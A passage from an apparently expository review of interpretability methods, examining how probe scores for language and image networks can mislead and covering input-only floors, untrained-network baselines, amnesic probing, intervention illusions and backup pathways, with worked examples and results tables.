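The ceiling can change too. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on data with more sampling noise. The score of a probe for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling, which Garg could calculate exactly for this task, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier data contained less information for the probe to find. The share of headroom recovered was 78% before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score does not show that the network's internal representation had deteriorated.

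Garg also calculated floors for well-known probes of language models, using only the models' input text. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes to predict a place's coordinates from Llama-2's activations on its name. Garg calculated the floor for these probes from counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name.

| Places | Floor | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
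|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |

Spelling accounts for much of the raw score even when the places span the world, but the probes score well above what spelling alone achieves. A name's letter sequences contain nearly all the information in the name, so in Pimentel and colleagues' sense of information, the model's representation would add little to the spelling. But a predictor that uses only spelling lacks knowledge it could not learn from the probe's training examples, such as where an unfamiliar town is. Llama-2 must have learned that in its own training.

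Little evidence for an internal map remains in the New York City results. The larger model's score is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's score is below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which a probe could use instead of a map. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form spatial models of a city, but larger models may just make better use of such clues. In Gurnee and Tegmark's own test on boroughs left out of training, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

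For truth probes, what a high score shows depends on how researchers test them. Marks and Tegmark reported a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In two of their datasets, which compare the sizes of numbers, a classifier given only the wording reaches 99% and 97%, so a high probe score within either dataset is weak evidence that the probe detects truth. But when Garg trained the wording classifier on both number datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%, which is chance. The published probes scored 97% on the same transfer, closing 94% of the gap between the wording classifier's score and 100%. Wording cannot explain that result, though the probes may track something close to truth rather than truth itself.

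Other transfers went badly. A probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 7% in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The wording classifier scored 0% because its clues were exactly reversed in the test statements. Garg does not normalise scores in such cases because a floor far below chance is not a meaningful starting point.

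The evidence is weakest for user attributes. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, as evidence that the model represents the person it is talking to. The probes scored 98%, 94%, 96% and 97%, and Garg's wording classifier scored 98%, 92%, 97% and 96%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text contained clues by design. Some of these clues were probably writing patterns specific to the model that produced the text. Garg's wording classifier scored only 76% to 90% when it was trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on those by Llama-2-Chat, using the three attributes available for this test. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its user, but testing this would require conversations that do not reveal the attribute.

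These normalised scores are approximate. Garg could not estimate a ceiling for the probes of places, truth and users, and set it to 1, which can make a model's share of the headroom look too small. A better text classifier might raise the floor, which would reduce the share further. The normalised score is also unstable when there is little headroom. For gender, a lead of about two percentage points becomes 27% of the headroom, and for education, a deficit of about one point becomes −24%. In such cases it is better to compare the raw scores, as Garg does.

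The floor also depends on which features the researcher counts as simple. In Garg's reanalysis of a network trained on the board game Othello, the floor rises from 62% to 80% as the features describe past moves in more detail. Garg therefore recommends choosing the features before seeing any probe scores, or reporting several floors. For the film reviews on which Di Palma and colleagues' probe scored 96%, an obvious floor would be the score of a classifier trained on word counts.

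### When the labels follow something else

A probe may also learn to detect something that tends to appear with the concept. For example, horses often stand in fields, so a probe trained on photos of horses may learn to detect grass. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much this affects concept activation vectors. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object from Broden, the labelled image set used in network dissection. For each kind of object, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without.

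Next, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected 50 images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any photos labelled as containing a horse. When tested on detecting the actual object, these second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

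This result does not mean that 74 of the 81 points come from backgrounds. The first probe's outputs determined the second probe's training images, so some similarity between the two was inevitable. The false positives for "horse" may also include cows, which share real features with horses. A more direct test kept the object and replaced the rest of the image with a random background. In a related set of runs, the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to chance.

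Some of that fall may be due to the artificial look of the edited images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained vectors to respond to the outlined object itself, and even the best of these reached only 61% on random backgrounds. But other evidence also points to the backgrounds. When the team mapped which parts of each image supported the ordinary probes' decisions, only about 16% of the positive evidence fell on the object. The probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

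The vectors still had some value. When the team applied TCAV to the vector for "dog", a small step along it raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. The vector apparently contained something about dogs mixed with other things, but its accuracy could not show how much of it was about dogs. The training data easily allowed such mixtures. With only 100 images and a very long activation for each, a linear probe could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 objects.

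The ordinary probes did better with more training images, and also when the position of a feature in the image was ignored. The main measurements come from one layer of one network, and only from objects that people can outline, so the size of the effect may differ for other layers, networks and kinds of concept. When the team repeated the TCAV test on other layers, most gave similar results, but in several late layers the "dog" vector did not clearly favour dog breeds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest that researchers rarely question supervised vectors because they are already named. A researcher who has trained a "horse" vector may assume that she already knows what activates it, which she would have to check for an unnamed direction.

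Checking for companions is limited in much the same way as the concept list, because someone has to suspect a companion before they can test for it. Putting the horses on random backgrounds exposes a probe that relies on grass, but it would not expose one that relies on saddles if the people who outlined the horses had included the saddles.

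## Untrained networks as a baseline

To run an untrained baseline, a researcher trains the same kind of probe on the activations of a second network with the same architecture but random starting weights. She doesn't have to choose simple features, as she would for a floor, or suspect a particular companion. Such probes often score surprisingly well. The untrained network has learned nothing about grammar or horses, so the probe's score must come from the input, the architecture or the probe itself.

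### Why random weights keep the input

Random weights scramble an input but lose little of the information in it. In a layer where each unit computes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs and responds only if the sum is positive, each unit divides the input space in two along a randomly tilted plane. If the angle between two inputs is φ degrees, the chance that a unit responds to only one of them is φ/180. In a layer of 1,000 units, about 333, give or take 15, would respond to only one of two inputs 60° apart, but only about 33 would for inputs 6° apart. The pattern of responses therefore preserves much of the geometry of the inputs.

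*Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) proves a version of this for data with a simple underlying structure. It also shows that a program can approximately recover a random layer's input from its output, with an error that shrinks like 1/√m as the number of units m grows.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a related result for the kind of transformer used in most language models. They take two different prompts, s and s′, and consider

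g(W) = ‖r(s; W) − r(s′; W)‖²,

where W stands for all the weights and r for the final activation of the last token. Because g is a very smooth function of the weights, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one set of weights for which it is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Randomly drawn weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability 1, and ordinary training preserves this. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that different sentences produce different activations, and this proof supplies the assumption for a large class of models.

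A good probe needs different activations to work with, and it also has to generalise from its training examples. Language makes this fairly easy because words recur. An untrained network may start by representing a word as a random list of numbers, but the list is the same every time, so a probe can memorise the word's tag, as in a control task. Later layers then mix in information about the neighbouring words. Engineers have long used random networks in reservoir computing, where they leave the network untrained and train only a classifier on its activations.

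### Untrained networks and grammar

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave an early demonstration of how much this baseline matters for probing. They studied LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a running state. They left two untrained and trained each of the others to translate, predict words, reproduce a sentence or predict the sentences around it. Then they trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word combines with the words around it.

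The table compares the better of the two untrained networks, read at its first LSTM layer, with the best trained network. The word-frequency baseline gives each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data.

| Task | Share of labelled sentences used | Word-frequency baseline | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
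| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

When the probes were trained on all the labels, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within about 8 on supertags. A researcher who saw only a score of 93% might have concluded that the network had learned grammar. On supertags, the untrained network beat the word-frequency baseline by about 14 points. That gain has to come from context, since the baseline already uses the word itself. So even a random network can combine neighbouring words in a way that helps a probe.

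With 1% of the labels, the untrained network fell below the word-frequency baseline on both tasks, while the best trained networks lost only about 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. Training had arranged the activations so that a probe could learn the tags from few examples. Description length measures much the same advantage, which may not show when a probe has plenty of labels.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained networks were identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a word a few positions away, choosing from about 1,000 words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than those on every trained one. This fits the suspected explanation. It also suggests that probes on the trained networks did not rely on the same method for tagging, because they tagged better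 than probes on the untrained networks when they should have tagged worse if they had.

Training can therefore make some information harder to read. Someone who successfully probed a trained LSTM for neighbouring words might credit training for that success, even though training had made those words harder to read.

Comparisons between layers need the baseline too. Earlier work on translation networks found parts of speech easier to read from the first layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in the untrained networks, so this pattern may come from the architecture more than from anything the networks learned about grammar.

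### Face-selective units without training

Claims about single units run into the same problem. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave random weights to AlexNet, the early image classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected. They showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, and looked for units in the last convolutional layer that responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. Across 100 random networks, they found an average of 250 such units among the layer's 43,264. (They counted each position in a unit's response map as a separate unit.)

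Few of these face-selective units can be false positives. Baek and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.001 without correcting for the number of units, but that would produce at most about 43 false positives on average. The units also responded more to new sets of faces, and less when the parts of a face were scrambled. A classifier that used only 465 face-selective units from untrained networks detected faces nearly as well as one that used the whole layer.

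Untrained networks also have units selective for objects other than faces. The same team found such units for 39 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. In *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022) tested untrained AlexNets on furniture and household objects. They found an average of 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors, but far fewer for beds, chairs, tables and three other classes. Both teams think objects with a simple shape produce similar responses in a random network, which makes units selective for them more likely.

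Baek and colleagues are mainly interested in brains, and they suggest that some selectivity for faces could arise before an animal has seen anything. Their result also undermines a common inference in interpretability. An untrained network may have as many face-selective units as a trained network of the same design, so finding 250 such units in a trained network does not show that it learned to detect faces. Training on images that included faces reduced the number of face-selective units, but the remaining units were more sharply tuned, and a classifier that used them detected faces better. The units' selectivity was therefore a better measure of what training had achieved than their number.

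The name of such a unit also depends on the comparison images. Neither experiment compared responses to faces with responses to toilets, so the same unit could have counted as face-selective in the first and toilet-selective in the second.

### Testing a probe against random networks

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people and asked it what the people were feeling. The signal appeared to respond significantly to the photos in 16 of 8,064 small regions, but in none after the team corrected for the number of tests.

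*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have a similar weakness. It gives the example of a probe that predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT with random weights. (Sparse autoencoders, too, can find plausible-looking latents in random transformers.) Correcting for multiple tests removes only the easiest cases. In the harder ones, a result is far above chance but no better than the same analysis would give on a random network. The paper therefore proposes this test:

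1. Choose a statistic T that measures success, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences left out of its training.
2. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record the result, T_obs.
3. Create B random versions of the network, called null networks, which keep the architecture but lack whatever training might have produced.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on each null network, training a new probe every time, to get T₁, …, T_B.
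5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of null networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe on the trained network gets 81% of test sentences right, and the researcher creates 100 null networks. If three of them reach 81% or more, p = 4/101, or about 0.040. If five do, p = 6/101, or about 0.059, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none do, p = 1/101, or about 0.0099, the smallest value possible with 100 null networks. Both numbers in each fraction include the trained network. If its score came from the same distribution as the null networks' scores, it would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, and would come first by chance once in 101 times.

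Twenty null networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. However, a researcher who tests each of BERT's 12 layers separately has the same multiple-testing problem as the salmon study. A simple correction divides the threshold by 12, giving about 0.0042, and she would need at least 239 null networks to reach it. Alternatively, she could use each network's highest layer score as T, for the trained and null networks alike.

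The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null networks each. For sentiment, it used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and averaged BERT's activations over the words in each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the fully random networks. This is probably because an average over words still carries much information about which words were present, even after random layers have transformed them. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger set of sentences might have revealed a difference. This result does not overturn Di Palma and colleagues' 96%, which came from a different model and many more labels. However, their best probe also read an early layer, where the same comparison would be useful.

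In the part-of-speech test, which used 500 sentences, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common tag.

The third probe repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test of place coordinates on a small Pythia model. The null networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and the trained model's final layers scored significantly higher than that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model eventually encodes space beyond what its embeddings contain. But layers that only copied the embeddings would also beat the null networks, because they would still score about 0.45. The final layers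 would have to score higher than that to support the paper's conclusion.

### Choosing what to randomise

The null network in the place-coordinate test kept the trained embeddings. Training had presumably put some geography into them, so the baseline included that geography. Randomizing the embeddings too would have changed what the test measured. The table lists the main choices.

| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
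|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture, inputs and labels | Did training improve the score? |
| Embeddings kept, other weights random | The above, plus what training stored in the embeddings | Did training the later layers improve the score? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Do the activations predict the labels at all, or is the probe fitting noise? |
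| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything the network had learned up to that point | Did later training improve the score? |

Shuffled labels are the easiest of these baselines to beat. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that assembles possible drug molecules from purchasable ingredients. They tested 11 chemical properties on 32,054 molecules. Some probes scored almost perfectly, and scores fell to chance when the team shuffled the labels. If they had used only this baseline, they might have concluded that the network had learned chemistry.

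An untrained network of the same architecture scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. For a standard measure of how drug-like a molecule is, R² was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without it. The untrained network was slightly better for molecular weight. The test with shuffled labels had shown that the probes were reading real information, but that information came from how the network's input describes each molecule's atoms and bonds. A S and colleagues used only one untrained network, so they could not measure how much results vary between untrained networks, but the gaps are so small that this hardly affects the conclusion.

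Other findings are much stronger in trained networks than in untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the individual dimensions of language models' activations. In untrained versions of Qwen and Gemma, none of the features passed the paper's threshold, and in an untrained Mistral only 11 did. Qwen's overall detection score was 0.80 with training and 0.61 without it, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper attributes the untrained model's 0.11 above chance to similarities between the input embeddings that persist through random layers. Researchers therefore can't assume that the untrained baseline will be high or low, and have to run it.

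Partly trained checkpoints can show when a score improved. Zhang and Bowman made a similar comparison by training networks on different amounts of text. For parts of speech, most of the improvement came with their smallest training set, 1 million sentences. The untrained network scored 93.8%, the word-predicting network trained on that set scored 96.4%, and the best result with more text was 97.0%.

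None of the nulls in the table can show whether the content of the training data mattered, which requires a second network trained in the same way on different data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses to language, relies mainly on a contrast between models trained on simple stories and models trained on computer code. It also uses random-weight models, but calls them "a matched reference, not a permutation null". A permutation p-value is calculated on the assumption that labels have no relation to activations, in which case the true labels are equivalent to one more shuffle. Nobody seriously believes that a trained network is equivalent to one more random draw, so the size of the gap between the trained and untrained scores is usually more informative than its statistical significance.

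### What the gap leaves open

A trained network may encode a concept even if a probe scores no higher on it than on an untrained network. In the drug-design network, a linear probe could read molecular size with an R² of 0.996, so the activations encode it, though they would without training too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the BERT layers that failed its part-of-speech test lack part-of-speech information. The gap between the trained and untrained scores measures how much training raised the score of a particular kind of probe, and it can be zero even when training changed the network a great deal. The trained drug-design network produces promising molecules that the untrained one cannot, but none of the 11 probes detected the difference.

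A network may also use information that it already encoded before training. If molecular size is easy to read from the untrained network, training may do little to make it easier, but later layers could still learn to rely on it. A researcher who dismissed size because it failed to beat the baseline might overlook something the trained network depends on.

Even if a variable is easier to read from a trained network than from an untrained one, the trained network may not use it, because training can make a variable easier to read as a side effect. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that removing highly selective units from networks harmed performance only slightly, and only in some cases.

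The baseline also can't show that a researcher has named the right concept. A network trained on photos will probably represent grass better than an untrained one, so a "horse" probe that actually detects grass would beat the baseline too.

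## Information that is present but not used

Training can make a variable easy to read from a network without giving it any effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which this is easy to check. It turns an input number x into an activation of three numbers, then takes a weighted sum of them:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

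If x is 3, the activation is (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. A linear probe can read x perfectly from the first number. But that number has a weight of 0, so changing it from 3 to 100 leaves the output at 3. The network encodes x in both the first and third numbers but uses only the third.

Large networks can hold a lot of information that they don't use. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer (a step that processes every token separately) expands the activation to 3,072 numbers, then compresses it to 768 by taking weighted sums. The expanded activation can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, without affecting the layer's output. A probe on the expanded activation can read from all of these directions.

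### Properties that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The tense of the main verbs might help with this, so they made it useless by keeping only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of all the pairs, then trained probes on both networks to tell past from present in other sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and again for its object.

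The table gives the probe accuracies for one of their four network designs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Holding a property constant never lowered the probe's score by more than 2.6 points across all four designs. The probes could not have memorised each verb's tense, because the relevant words in their test sentences did not appear in their training sentences.

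Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the team started with random embeddings instead, the tense score for this design fell from 82.5% to 61.4% on the full training data. Even then, holding tense constant made little difference (63.1%, against 63.8% for the comparison network).

The team used a parser to find the past-tense pairs, and its labels matched those in the probing dataset only 89% of the time. Some present-tense sentences probably remained, so tense may have been slightly useful after all. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. Although c was irrelevant to the task, probes detected it well above chance. They detected it less well in smaller networks,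 which did the task just as accurately, so networks may keep more irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

### Amnesic probing

To test whether a network uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the network then does at its own task. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
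2. Scale the probe's direction to length 1, call it ŵ, and remove it from every activation: h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ. All inputs now have the same position along ŵ, namely 0. For a property with K labels, remove K directions.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure its performance.
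5. Repeat step 4 with the same number of random directions removed instead.

Step 3 is necessary because several directions can carry the same information. Step 5 shows how much damage comes from having fewer dimensions alone. As a control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network back the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its last layer. If performance returned, losing that property was enough to explain the damage.

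They applied this to BERT's final activations, which BERT uses to predict words. In the main experiment, the words were visible in the input, and BERT predicted 94% of them correctly before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
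| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT's activations fairly well, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction at all. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses something close to parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but the evidence for it is weak. They removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

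Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). With only six properties, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.9 to be significant, so this result is weak evidence for the conclusion often drawn from it, that probe accuracy doesn't indicate whether a model uses a property. The effects are also hard to compare because the number of directions removed varied from 22 to 738. The two phrase-boundary results are more convincing than the correlation.

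These results also apply only to BERT's last step. When the team hid the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, removing information about where phrases start from layers 5 and 7 did reduce accuracy somewhat. Removing part-of-speech information in this setting reduced accuracy most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network. A property may therefore matter most in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read.

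### When removal damages something else

When a probe relies on features that are only correlated with its concept, removing the probe's direction also removes part of those features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, illustrate this with a network that encodes a person's profession and gender. Suppose the network's activation has two numbers, the first for profession and the second for gender, and its output depends only on whether the first is positive. Profession and gender are correlated in the probe's training examples, so the gender probe learns the direction ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1).

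Take two people with the same profession but different genders, with activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their positions along ŵ are 2.2 and −1. Removing ŵ gives

(1, 2) − 2.2·(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

(1, −2) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2).

The network now assigns them different professions. It did not use gender before the removal, but its errors afterwards would suggest that it had.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for gender can learn a direction that also depends on profession, even when gender alone is enough for perfect accuracy. A common type of linear classifier chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin around the hardest examples. If profession helps to separate those examples, the classifier will give it some weight.

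They then tested the removal method used in amnesic probing on networks that had no reason to use the concept. One network judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". The team trained it on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so it could not learn to rely on negation. Yet whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, repeating the removal eventually reduced the network to guessing. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. In each case, someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the network used the concept.

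Stopping the removal earlier may not solve the problem. In an artificial task, Kumar and colleagues found that a partly altered network could depend on the concept more than the original did. Comparing with random directions also does not help, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with the correlated feature. Giving the labels back to the model is a better check. For grammatical relations, this restored BERT's accuracy to only 74%, which Elazar and colleagues took as a sign that the removal had also taken out other information.

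More precise methods remove fewer directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original amnesic probing method with two newer ones on three tasks. On two of them, the original method did less damage than removing random directions, so it provided no evidence that the networks used the information. The newer methods never did less damage than random removal, and with them the networks also recovered better when the labels were restored.

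An intervention can also change the property's value instead of removing the property, as Tigges and colleagues did when they swapped the sentiment component between two reviews. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges interventions by whether they fully change the target property and whether they leave other properties alone. By this standard, changing a value was more reliable than removing the property. The paper therefore argues that the failures of removal don't count against causal tests in general.

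### When a swap activates an idle pathway

Swaps can mislead too, as the three-number network shows. Its second number is always 0, but would affect the output if it changed. Consider a direction halfway between the first and second numbers, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Run the network on x = 3, and replace the activation's component along v with its value for x = 5. The activation changes from (3, 0, 3) to

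(3, 0, 3) + [(5 − 3)/√2]·v = (4, 1, 3),

and the output becomes 0·4 + 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. The network behaves exactly as if the input had been 5, so v seems to be where it stores x. But the third number, which normally carries x to the output, is still 3. The swap read the difference between the inputs from the first number, which the output ignores, and used it to change the second, which is normally idle.

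Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that says Mary and John went shopping and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to, the model adds "Mary". Earlier work had traced which components carry the order of the names. The team used an algorithm that searches for a direction along which a swap changes the output. They applied it to an MLP layer that the earlier work had found unimportant, and to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

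| What the team swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Only the direction found | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a component that the layer's output weights ignore. Swapping the whole layer even strengthened the preference slightly. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. The ignored part there is what three attention heads, which move information between tokens, cannot read. The algorithm also found such a direction when the team replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, so finding one is poor evidence that the layer had learned anything about names.

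Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a direction that faithfully represents a variable will usually have an ignored part. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between "real" and "illusory" directions is artificial in the three-number network, because rotating the activation can swap their roles. But they reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

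Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can be large even when the model's output barely changes. For example, a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three effects of this size together could reverse it.

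The two sides disagree more about the word "illusion" than about this layer. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. A researcher who swapped only the one direction and looked only at the average preference could easily have concluded the opposite. Swapping the whole component as well is an easy check, and in this case the result correctly cast doubt on that conclusion.

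### Backup pathways

Interventions can also miss information that a network does use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The table shows the effect of each intervention.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
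| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A and B to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting either A or B by setting it to 0 changes nothing, so a researcher who deleted them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If she looked instead for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, she would find two equally good answers, A alone and B alone. Setting either unit to 1 while X is 0 changes the output, which shows that both are connected to it. Copying A from a run with X = 1 into one with X = 0 also changes the output, but copying it the other way does not, because B is still 1. The right interventions are obvious in this network, but finding them in a large one is an open problem, especially if a backup works only for some inputs.

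*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation is usually incomplete. Deletion can therefore often still identify the few components that matter far more than the rest, but it may misjudge borderline cases.

A similar problem arises when a network keeps two copies of a variable. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that a probe may read one copy while the network uses the other. In the three-number network, a probe might rely only on the first number. Erasing that number would leave the output unchanged, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network does not use x. A new probe would still find x in the third number, showing that the removal was incomplete.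 *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs it.

### Recent tests of probe directions

Several papers from 2026 compare how well a direction predicts a concept with how much it affects the output, and most find that the two are related, but only loosely. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the direction of a truth probe from a language model, which reversed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. It then looked for the source of this effect among 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder. The latents most closely aligned with the probe did not have the largest effect. Removing the 16 most aligned latents changed 6.8% of cases, while removing 16 that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output changed 12.1%. Removing random latents changed 0.7%.

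Probes seem to gain some accuracy from directions that have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on those layers. Their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but they became much better for steering (pushing activations along a direction to change the output). In the main tests of *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which covered three models, the best direction for reading a concept was never the best for steering. The same was true in 59 of 60 cases in a layer-by-layer comparison for truthfulness and sentiment.

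A higher probe score can still be informative. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions associated with capitulation, a model's tendency to give way and change its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first score was clearly better than chance. Removing a third, with a score of 0.778, reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that a statistically significant probe score is not enough to tell whether removing a direction will change the model's behavior.

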